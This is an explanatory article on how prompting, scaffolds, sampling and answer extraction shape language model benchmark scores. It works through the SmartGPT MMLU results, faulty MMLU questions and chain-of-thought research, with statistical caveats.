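# How prompting and scaffolding raise language model benchmark scores, and how to judge and compare the results

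## What a benchmark score measures

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and safety teams use them to help decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards.

A benchmark score depends on the model and on the instructions it was given, how long its reply could be, how many tries it got, and the software that picked the final answer out of its text. In 2023, for example, a pipeline called SmartGPT raised GPT-4's score on a well-known exam benchmark without any change to GPT-4 itself. Published tables usually give only the model's name beside the score.

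### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one may take several. From all the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until a token marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

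There is more than one way to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely token, which is why evaluators write "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding.

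With sampling, a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its performance on that question is more accurately described as a probability of answering correctly. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so writing out a calculation before the answer changes the probabilities of the possible answers. This written-out working is called chain-of-thought, and developers train reasoning models to produce it unprompted.

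### The benchmarks that recur

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam benchmark MMLU. It has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many of the questions come from practice papers for real exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

GPQA is a set of 448 hard four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that the answers would be difficult to find by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its Diamond subset as the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the full set, experts scored 65%, and the non-experts scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question with web access.

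GSM8K and MATH are two common mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, and its test set has 1,319 of them. MATH consists of competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and similar fields. Many evaluators run only a 500-problem subset of it, MATH-500.

The remaining benchmarks test agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require them to search the web, read files and combine what they find into one short, checkable answer. SWE-bench uses real bug reports and feature requests from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. SWE-bench's website lists 2,294 such problems from 12 Python projects, and a subset of 500, called SWE-bench Verified, that people have checked. Terminal-Bench gives the model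 a computer terminal and a job to do in it, such as compiling a program or training a small model. Each task has an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a reference solution and a set of tests, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

Most of these benchmarks are now saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when differences in its scores no longer separate models of different capability. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. MATH-500 is also saturated, and GSM8K is easier still. Reports on several leading models now omit both MMLU and MATH-500, though *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment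 of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a developer can have other reasons for leaving a score out.

GPQA-Diamond took longer to saturate. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, dropped it from its main index in September 2026 as saturated. Vals AI, another tester, has stopped running it on new models. On its archived leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond*, the best model scores 95.45% and the runner-up 95.20%, a difference of about half a question on the 198-question test.

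SWE-bench Verified is in a similar state. Kaliaperumal lists independent runs from July 2026 at 93% to 97%, and R&D World (2026) gives 95.0% and 95.5% for two Anthropic models, from the company's own documents. The benchmark also suffers from contamination, which means that test problems or their solutions get into the training data and a model can then reproduce an answer without working it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave this as the reason for recommending SWE-bench Pro instead. A benchmark can also stop ranking systems before scores get near 100%. Scores on SWE-bench's own leaderboard are lower, with the top ten systems at roughly 76% to 80% this year. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared those ten systems pair by pair and found that none of the 45 differences was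 statistically significant.

Terminal-Bench has remained useful because its maintainers replace its tasks. Version 2.1 is saturated, with a top score of 87.64% on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, which has also been archived. Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks, and the best systems solved about 34% of them. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks, two of them because every model in the latest generation had solved them in five out of five attempts. In late November 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page was 67.2%, so this version still leaves room for improvement.

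A benchmark is saturated only relative to a group of models. The GPQA-Diamond leaderboard cannot separate its top models, but its scores run down to 27%, and it separates weaker models well. Saturation limits what anyone can learn about a technique, since a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points. Studies of prompting therefore often use older or smaller models.

### One exam question, five choices

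A scaffold is the software around a model that writes its prompts, calls it, gives it tools and decides when to stop. Many papers call it a "harness". For SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench, it is a substantial program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, that runs in a loop. It builds a prompt from the task description, the list of tools and the record of earlier steps. If the model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. The scaffold also shortens the record when it grows too long and retries after errors. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model has access only to what the scaffold passes to it at each step. A model and its scaffold, tools and budget together make up a system.

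The scaffold for a multiple-choice exam can be a short script. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example from MMLU's high-school mathematics section: if 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The answer is C, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps. Even with a short script, whether a model gets the mark depends on at least five choices by the evaluator.

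Anyone who runs a benchmark has to choose how to word the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues used one that opened with a line naming the subject and ended with the word "Answer:", but other evaluators are free to use different wording. Epoch AI, a research organisation, listed the templates that four public code libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, and all four differ. Two of the libraries come from OpenAI. One uses a prompt with instructions to think step by step and put the answer letter on the last line in a fixed format, and its default temperature is 0.5. The other uses a prompt that contains only a request for a letter, and its default temperature is 1.0.

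The evaluator may also place solved examples, or exemplars, before the real question. MMLU supplies five for each subject, and a "five-shot" score uses all five. In the original set-up, the exemplars gave only the letter of the correct answer, so they showed the format and the type of problem but not how to solve it. Vals AI's five exemplars for GPQA each include a worked explanation before the letter. Artificial Analysis uses no exemplars because it considers plain instructions closer to how modern chat models work.

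A score also depends on how much room the model has to reason. In the original MMLU procedure, the evaluators compared the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D directly after "Answer:" and took the most probable as its choice. On a question that asks for a conversion from baps to daps, the model therefore had to answer without writing down the intermediate value of 70 yaps. Under a prompt that invites working, it can write out both conversions before giving the letter. Limits on output length also affect how much working the model can write. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows 16,384 tokens for models that do not reason by default, and as many as the developer permits for those that do.

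A model's expected score can depend heavily on how many answers an evaluator samples and how the evaluator scores them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try. With one try, its expected score is 60%. If the evaluator submits the most common of three answers, the expected score rises to roughly 65%, because at least two tries are correct 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If the evaluator gives credit when any of the three is correct, it rises to 93.6% (1 − 0.4³). Averaging the marks over three tries makes the estimate steadier but leaves the expected score at 60%.

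The last step is answer extraction. A program usually searches the reply for a pattern, and Vals AI's pattern for GPQA accepts phrases such as "answer is" or "Answer:" followed by a letter in brackets. It would miss a reply that ends "so it takes 40 daps", even though the number is right, and one that ends "the answer is C", because the letter isn't in brackets. A stricter pattern lowers the scores of models that don't follow formatting instructions, even if their arithmetic is good.

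Agent benchmarks add the tools, the handling of the record and the stopping rule to these five. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on SWE-bench Verified results.

### Three questions that a score may have to answer

People consult scores to find out which of two models is better under equal conditions, which system they should deploy, or how much a model can do at its best. These call for different tests, and the answers can disagree. Take two models, X and Y, with invented results on one coding benchmark:

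| | Same scaffold for both | Developer's own product | Best result after weeks of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 62% | 64%, at $0.50 a task | 71% |
| Model Y | 57% | 69%, at $4 a task | 74% |

Readers who want to compare the models themselves should look at the first column, which comes from a test that keeps everything except the model fixed, including the scaffold. SWE-bench does this in its default view of the Verified subset, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source scaffold, and its maintainers say they do not tune the set-up to raise scores. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 with the same scaffold, a limit of 500 steps and three attempts per task.

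Setting equal conditions still takes some judgement. Artificial Analysis sets temperature 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends something else, so it does not aim for identical settings. The ranking also holds only for the chosen scaffold. Zhang and colleagues write a score as *B*(*M*, *H*), a function of the model *M* and the scaffold *H*. A locked test compares *B*(X, *H*\*) with *B*(Y, *H*\*), where *H*\* is the chosen scaffold. If that scaffold makes the model check its own work, for instance, it will help an overconfident model more than a cautious one, and a different scaffold might reverse the order. Zhang and colleagues propose running every model in several scaffolds, which costs correspondingly more.

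The first column is of little use to a company choosing a product, because the company will never run Y in the shared scaffold. It needs scores and prices for complete systems, as customers would get them, on tasks that resemble its own work. Terminal-Bench lists its 3.0 results as a model plus the product that ran it, with the cost alongside. Even with this information, the system with the highest score may not be the best buy. If a person has to repair each failed task at a cost of *F* dollars, X costs 0.50 + 0.36*F* dollars per task on average and Y costs 4 + 0.31*F*, so Y is the better buy only when a repair costs more than $70.

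What a model can do at its best matters most when the ability is dangerous. If a safety team had decided that 70% on this benchmark calls for stronger safeguards, both models would qualify, but neither of the first two columns would have shown that. To measure a model's best performance, evaluators try different prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets until they stop finding improvements. This is called elicitation. Epoch AI advises that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that measuring frontier capability requires leading products such as Claude Code.

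Such a search needs separate sets of tasks for tuning and for the final score. Otherwise, the winning set-up may simply suit the questions the evaluators used to tune it. A success under honest conditions shows that the model can do the task with that much help, but a failure may mean only that nobody has found the right set-up yet. The 71% for X is therefore a lower bound on its ability, and another month of work might raise it.

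## SmartGPT: checking a claimed gain step by step

SmartGPT began as an attempt at elicitation by one person, Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained. In his May 2023 video *GPT 4 is Smarter than You Think*, he argued that GPT-4's published benchmark results understated its abilities. OpenAI had reported 86.4% on MMLU, using five exemplars per subject, but Philip estimated that the same model could reach about 93%. He had no way to call GPT-4 from a program, so he pasted every prompt by hand into the chat website, which allowed 25 messages every three hours.

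### Five calls for one answer

SmartGPT calls GPT-4 five times for each question. The first three calls use the same prompt, which contains the question and an instruction to work through it step by step. GPT-4 samples its tokens, so the three replies differ, and some may be right while others are wrong. In the fourth call, GPT-4 plays a "researcher" who looks for flaws in the three replies. In the fifth, it plays a "resolver" who uses the researcher's comments to choose the best reply and write an improved final answer.

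Philip guessed that step-by-step wording helps because similar phrases occur in tutorials and expert explanations, so the prompt steers GPT-4 towards that kind of text. He took three replies to even out some of the randomness of sampling. He put the criticism in a separate call because GPT-4 seemed to get confused when one prompt contained too many tasks. A paper he discusses tested a single prompt for an answer, a critique and a reconsidered answer, and that prompt did not do best. Later experiments separately and directly tested whether models can reliably find their own mistakes.

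One of the video's examples is a question from a TED talk: if five items of clothing take five hours to dry in the sun, how long do 30 take? GPT-4 usually answered 30 hours. SmartGPT consistently answered five hours, which is correct if there is room to lay everything out. Examples like this show that the pipeline can correct a wrong answer but not how often it does, so Philip used MMLU to measure that.

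The pipeline he recommended differs slightly from the one he tested. A few days before the video came out, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 81% when asked plainly, 86% with "Let's think step by step" and 89% with a longer instruction that an automated search had found. Philip put the longer instruction into SmartGPT, but he had already run his formal logic and college mathematics tests with the shorter one.

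### Three small tests

Philip picked subjects he expected to be hard for GPT-4. He started with the first 25 questions in formal logic, where GPT-3 had scored little better than chance. He gave no exemplars, because ordinary users don't supply any, and opened a new chat for each question.

| Subject | Questions | Plain question | Step by step (average of three replies) | After the resolver | Cut in errors, plain to resolver |
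|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 25 | 68% | 74–75% | 84% | 50% |
| College mathematics | 15 | 40% | 53.5% | 60% | 33% |
| Machine learning | about 20 | 65% | 71.6% | 80% | 43% |

Philip doesn't say how many machine learning questions he used, but all three percentages for that subject fit 20 questions, with 13 right, then an average of 14.3, then 16. He marked strictly in at least one case, counting a formal logic question as wrong because the resolver gave both a right and a wrong answer.

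He also noticed that neither the researcher nor the resolver caught most errors in multiplication, division or counting. Sometimes one of the three replies was right, but the resolver chose another.

The estimate of 93% comes from the formal logic result, where the resolver halved the error rate from 32% to 16%. GPT-4's error rate on the whole of MMLU was 13.6%, and halving it to 6.8% gives a score of 93.2%. That would have been well above the estimate for human experts. Philip also thought GPT-4 would probably pass 95% before the end of 2023, given exemplars and tools such as a calculator.

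This extrapolation has several weak points. The halving held in only one of the three subjects. Over all 60 or so questions, errors fell from 24 to 14, or 42%, although using that figure lowers the estimate only to about 92%. More seriously, Philip measured the cut against plain questions with no exemplars, then applied it to a score that OpenAI had obtained with five exemplars. Those exemplars may already have removed some of the errors that the pipeline removes.

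The choice of subjects matters even more. Philip also tried high school psychology and prehistory, but stopped because SmartGPT answered everything correctly. Subjects like these have little room for a gain, so leaving them out makes the average gain look larger than it would be on the full exam. Much of MMLU also tests recall, and writing out steps does little to help when the model doesn't know a fact. If a third of GPT-4's errors were on questions that need reasoning, and the pipeline halved only those errors, the score would rise from 86.4% to 88.7%.

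### How much 25 questions can establish

In formal logic GPT-4 got 17 of 25 questions right when asked plainly and 21 with the full pipeline, a gain of 16 percentage points. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two independent runs, the variances add:

√(0.68 × 0.32/25 + 0.84 × 0.16/25) ≈ 0.119.

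A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors, or 23 points, so the gain is 16 points plus or minus 23. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 39.

The two runs were not independent, though, because they used the same 25 questions. In a paired comparison, questions that GPT-4 got right both times or wrong both times cancel out. Let *b* be the number of questions that it got right only with the pipeline, and *c* the number that it got right only when asked plainly. The standard error of the gain is then

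√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The pipeline fixed four more answers than it spoiled (*b* − *c* = 4), but Philip did not report *b* and *c* separately. The margin would be about 14 points instead of 23 if the pipeline fixed four answers and spoiled none, and about 26 if it fixed eight and spoiled four, the most the totals allow.

These margins are rough with so few changed answers, so it is more reliable to treat each change as a coin toss. If the pipeline made no real difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. Researchers usually want a probability of 1 in 20 or less before they call a difference significant, so the formal logic result falls short even in the best case.

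The evidence is stronger when the three subjects are combined. Assuming there were 20 machine learning questions, GPT-4 got 36 of 60 right when asked plainly and 46 after the resolver. If the pipeline fixed ten answers and spoiled none, a split that one-sided would arise by chance about one time in 512. Even if it fixed 15 and spoiled five, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The pipeline probably helped on these hard subjects, but the size of the gain is very uncertain, and Philip chose the subjects partly by looking at early results.

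In the pooled results, the step-by-step instruction alone raised the count from 36 to an average of 41, and adding the researcher and resolver raised it to 46. The second half of the gain may have come from the criticism, or simply from GPT-4 having three attempts to choose from. Taking the most common of the three replies would have helped to separate these explanations, using three calls instead of five, but Philip did not report such a vote.

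### The August run

Philip then teamed up with Josh Stapleton, a machine learning engineer who wrote code to run the tests automatically. They presented the results in a second video, *SmartGPT* (August 2023). The system had changed a lot since May. They dropped the researcher and resolver because running them on thousands of questions would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, and they would have had to search pages of text by hand for each final answer. The August score therefore does not test self-criticism.

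The two remaining techniques were tailored exemplars and repeated sampling. Philip and Stapleton judged that 21 of the 57 subjects needed more reasoning than MMLU's letter-only exemplars encourage, so for those subjects they wrote or collected exemplars with the reasoning spelled out. They kept the standard exemplars for the other 36. They also sampled nine replies to each question and submitted the most common answer, which helps when wrong answers are more scattered than right ones.

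GPT-4 scored 88.4% on MMLU, two points above OpenAI's figure. The GPT-4 run covered only 2,850 of the 14,042 questions in the released test set, to save money. (The original MMLU paper lists 14,079 questions.) GPT-3.5 was cheap enough to run on the full released set, which produced about 126,000 answers, and its score rose from 70% to 73.7%.

Sampling error is a much smaller problem here than in May. On 2,850 questions, a score of 88.4% has a margin of about 1.2 points, so 86.4% lies outside it. The margin could be somewhat wider, however. Philip and Stapleton describe the subset as representative and weighted to official standards, and 2,850 is exactly 50 questions for each of 57 subjects. If they did draw 50 from each and then weighted subjects by size, 50 professional law questions would determine 11% of the score. The margin would then be roughly 1.7 points, still slightly less than the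 two-point gain.

It is harder to work out what caused the gain. OpenAI's 86.4% came from an earlier version of GPT-4. Philip and Stapleton used the newest version available, and Philip acknowledged that it might have got better or worse at some topics. He also suspected that OpenAI had since trained the model on step-by-step solutions, because it now used step-by-step phrases unprompted and his original instruction seemed to help less. If he was right, training now produced part of the improvement that the prompt had once produced.

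Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, later tested many models on the full exam with Stanford's HELM software and five standard exemplars. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, current when the August video came out, scored 82.4%. Measured from that score, the gain from the new exemplars and the voting would be six points instead of two. But this comparison is also flawed. OpenAI had tested a private snapshot of the model, and Mai and Liang also scored other companies' models up to five points below their published results, so some of the difference from OpenAI's score may come from Mai and Liang's prompts. The uncertainty about the baseline is about four points, twice the gain that Philip and Stapleton reported.

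Philip and Stapleton marked the answers by hand, which may also have contributed to the gain. A person can credit correct answers that an extraction program would miss, but may also mark doubtful answers generously if they hope for a high score. Philip and Stapleton reduced both effects by writing exemplars that always ended with the final answer in the same form. They also published every answer so that others could check the marking.

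To find out how much each change affected the score, they would have needed to run one version of GPT-4 on the same 2,850 questions with the standard exemplars, then with the new exemplars, then with the vote added, and mark all three runs the same way. Without those runs, the 88.4% measures only the system as a whole. It still shows that two people who had each spent a four-figure sum could use already public methods to get a higher score from GPT-4 than its developer had published.

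Other researchers soon took prompting further. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* described Medprompt, a set of prompting methods that the company applied to GPT-4 on general benchmarks after a few days' work. In the December 2023 video *Phi-2, Imagen-2, Optimus-Gen-2*, Philip reported Microsoft's MMLU score as 90.1%. That fits his August forecast that prompt engineering could take GPT-4 to between 90% and 92%, but it is well short of the 95% he had expected in May.

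### Errors in the exam

The most lasting result of the August run was a by-product of marking by hand, which exposed faults in the test itself. One business ethics question consisted of little more than the words "demand reduction", followed by options such as "1, 3, 4" and "2, 3, 4". Whoever copied it from its source had left out the four numbered statements that the options refer to. GPT-3.5 picked a letter anyway. GPT-4's replies helped draw attention to the problem, but a program that searched only for a letter would have marked them wrong without anyone noticing.

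Philip spent weeks tracing questions back to their sources. In business ethics, he found that 13 out of 100 questions were missing vital context. In other subjects, the answer key was wrong. For example, MMLU's answer to a virology question about the number of known human polyomaviruses is 100, but the quiz the question came from gives 10. Some philosophy questions refer to an argument they don't include. In college chemistry, one of the five standard exemplars has a wrong answer. Philip concluded that this compromised every model's result in that subject, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because nobody had measured how one bad exemplar out of five affects a score.

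Philip and Stapleton counted at least 80 faulty questions, thought that the full test probably had hundreds, and estimated that these could change scores by up to two points. The faulty questions probably also explain why the video's full title gives a score of 89.0% when the run scored 88.4%. The difference is about 17 questions out of 2,850, and a partial correction for faulty questions might add that many. This explanation is only an inference from the numbers, and 88.4% is the figure to compare with other published scores.

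Not everyone thought the errors mattered much. In *broken benchmark mmlu* (2023), a discussion of the video on the forum LessWrong, a commenter named Dan H, apparently MMLU's lead author Dan Hendrycks, wrote that almost all datasets contain some wrong labels. He guessed that 1% to 2% of MMLU's were wrong, against very roughly 10% for many multiple-choice datasets labelled by online workers. Another commenter replied that such errors matter more as models' scores approach 100%, and asked whether a corrected second version would be worth making.

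The true figure turned out to be higher, at least on a broad definition of an error. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, credited the SmartGPT video with pointing out some of the faults and set out to measure them systematically. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and looked for the original source where they could. Allowing for the different sizes of the subjects, they estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty:

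| Fault | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question or missing context | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

If Dan H meant only wrong answers in the answer key, his guess was about right. In business ethics, the experts found 14 faulty questions in 100, all of them unclear, which is close to Philip's 13.

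A model can still be marked correct on a faulty question. It may guess what a vague question means, or the question and its wrong answer may have been in its training data. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and they suggested memorisation as a possible reason. A model that could answer every sound question correctly, and had memorised no answers, would be marked wrong on most of the 2% of questions that have a wrong key or no correct option, and on some of the ambiguous ones. It would probably score between 93.5% and 98%. Philip's May estimate of 93% for GPT-4 was therefore just below the range for a perfect model.

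The faults are unevenly spread across subjects. Virology had 57 faulty questions in 100, while prehistory, which Philip had dropped as too easy, had none. Formal logic had 13, nine of which had more than one correct option. At that rate, about three of the 25 formal logic questions in Philip's first test would be faulty, and the total gain was four questions. The college mathematics result is less likely to be affected, since that subject had only one faulty question in 100, but it comes from just 15 questions and a gain of three.

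Removing bad questions can also change rankings, although small samples are again a problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on the full HELM leaderboard, but it tied for first when Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models on the sound virology questions alone. Only 43 of the 100 questions were sound, and the ten models' scores ranged from 86% to 93%, or 37 to 40 correct answers.

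## Chain-of-thought gains and the choice of baseline

About half of SmartGPT's gain in May 2023 came from a single instruction to work through the question step by step. Such a gain is measured against a baseline, so its size also depends on how the evaluator obtained the baseline answers. Philip typed his baseline questions into a chat window, where GPT-4 could write out some working before it answered, even without being told to.

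### Why written working raises accuracy

A language model produces each token by running the text so far through a stack of layers once, with each layer building on the results of the layers below. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before a token comes out, and the limit is the same for easy and hard questions. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token enters at the bottom layer on the next run, so the model can build on a result it has already reached. That result stays in the text, which serves as working memory for every later run.

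*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a question about how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model replied 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Without written steps, the model had to do both the subtraction and the addition in the run that produced the answer, whereas with them that run only had to add 3 and 6, because the 3 was already written. Current models can often do a sum this small in one run, but the same limit applies to longer calculations.

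In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Without written steps, a network's depth limits how many serial calculations it can do. With *T* written steps the limit rises to *T*, and a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a logic circuit with *T* gates can. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks such as combining a long series of shuffles of the same few items, where each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Networks that had to answer at once needed great depth or failed, while those that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers. Shallow networks could do modular addition without written steps, because it splits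 into parts that a network can compute in parallel.

The benefit of chain of thought also depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a network gains very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the network can do things it almost certainly could not do otherwise, such as tracking the state of a simple machine through a long list of inputs. These proofs concern what a network could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find.

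### The founding results

Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples with the reasoning spelled out and put them before each test question. Their baseline used the same examples with only the answers. Spelling out the reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, from 18% to 57%. Models well below 100 billion parameters did not benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Even large models gained very little or got worse on problems that take only one step, as the serial-steps explanation would predict.

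Wei and colleagues tested three other explanations for the gain. It might come only from writing down the right equation. It might come from extra computation of any kind, which they tested by having the model write a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. Or the reasoning might help the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case reasoning placed after the answer should work as well. On GSM8K, writing the equation alone helped only a little, and the other two variants scored about the same as the baseline.

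The dots result needs some qualification because PaLM was not trained to use filler dots, and a row of dots as long as an equation is much shorter than a written solution. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that such dots can raise accuracy on problems that split into parallel parts, if the network has been suitably trained. Dots give the network more room for parallel calculation but carry no intermediate result from one run to the next. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes this as wider computation, as opposed to the deeper computation that written steps allow.

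Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that chain-of-thought gains do not require exemplars. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked for the final answer in a second call. This raised the GSM8K score of an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight worked exemplars instead, the model scored 48.7%, and with eight exemplars that gave only the answers, it scored 15.6%.

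Kojima and colleagues also ran their tests with two different phrases for drawing out the final answer. One was tailored to the answer format, and the other was simply "The answer is". For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the choice of phrase decided whether there was any gain at all:

| StrategyQA accuracy | Tailored phrase | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 12.7% | 54.3% |
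| Step by step | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| Gain | +42.1 points | −2.0 points |

A coin toss would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the marking program could not find a yes or no in most replies. The 42-point gain came from a broken baseline, since accuracy with step-by-step reasoning hardly changed between the two columns.

### Where the gains are

Chain-of-thought prompting soon became standard for every kind of question. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps on all of them, using 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% without chain-of-thought and 56.8% with it.

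Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. This is another reason to doubt Philip's extrapolation from formal logic to the whole exam.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out by having models write a short Python program as a plan for each GSM8K problem. Models that answered immediately after writing the plan gained little. Working through the plan in writing helped much more, and running the program in a Python interpreter usually worked best. Written reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by keeping track of a calculation, which software does more reliably where it is available.

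More recent studies mostly report shrinking benefits. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tabulates claims from many of them. In a 2025 Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues ran each question 25 times and found that step-by-step prompts still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but added almost nothing to reasoning models. Khan (2025) found that a constrained form of chain-of-thought helped GPT-4o but did worse than the ordinary kind on GPT-5. Preet and colleagues (2026) found small gains from prompting techniques, while switching on a model's reasoning mode added 2 to 13 points.

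Yet Ariel and colleagues found very large gains. With any reasoning mode off, the median open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) gained 50 points on GSM8K and 31 points on MATH-500 from a step-by-step instruction. The disagreement comes partly from differences between models and tasks, and partly from what the models did when they were supposed to answer directly.

### Models that reason when told not to

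To measure how much chain-of-thought improves accuracy, an evaluator needs to know the model's accuracy without it. Evaluators usually ask the model for only the answer, and Ariel and colleagues call the resulting accuracy the requested baseline. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning anyway.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often this happens. They ran six models with the reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting, and had another model judge whether the text around each answer contained a real step of inference. They then added an instruction to answer directly without reasoning. For four of the models, they also wrote the start of the reply themselves, up to the opening of an answer box, and graded what the model put in the box.

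| Answer format | Replies with visible reasoning, mode off | The same, with the strict instruction | Accuracy, mode off (four models) | Accuracy, answer started for the model (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

On open-ended mathematics, switching off the reasoning mode changed where the models reasoned but did not stop them. The strict instruction had some effect, and it lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

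The answer format itself causes part of this pattern. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other formats, one asking for the number without options and one asking whether a proposed answer was right. They tested one model, Qwen3-32B, which reasoned visibly in 87% of its replies to the multiple-choice questions, 90% when it had to produce the number, and only 37% when it had to judge a proposed answer. A requested baseline is therefore least reliable on benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, where chain-of-thought also helps most.

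### Requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues tested what this does to measured gains. Their panel had 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model answered every question in three conditions:

- With chain-of-thought, the prompt contained the sentence that Kojima and colleagues made famous.
- In the requested baseline, the prompt told the model to give only its final answer, without any working.
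- In the forced baseline, the evaluators used the same request but also wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply, then stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

A model's gain is its chain-of-thought accuracy minus its accuracy under one of the baselines. Ariel and colleagues used GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. They averaged results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that the results wouldn't depend on the wording of any one prompt, and set aside another 24 for later checks.

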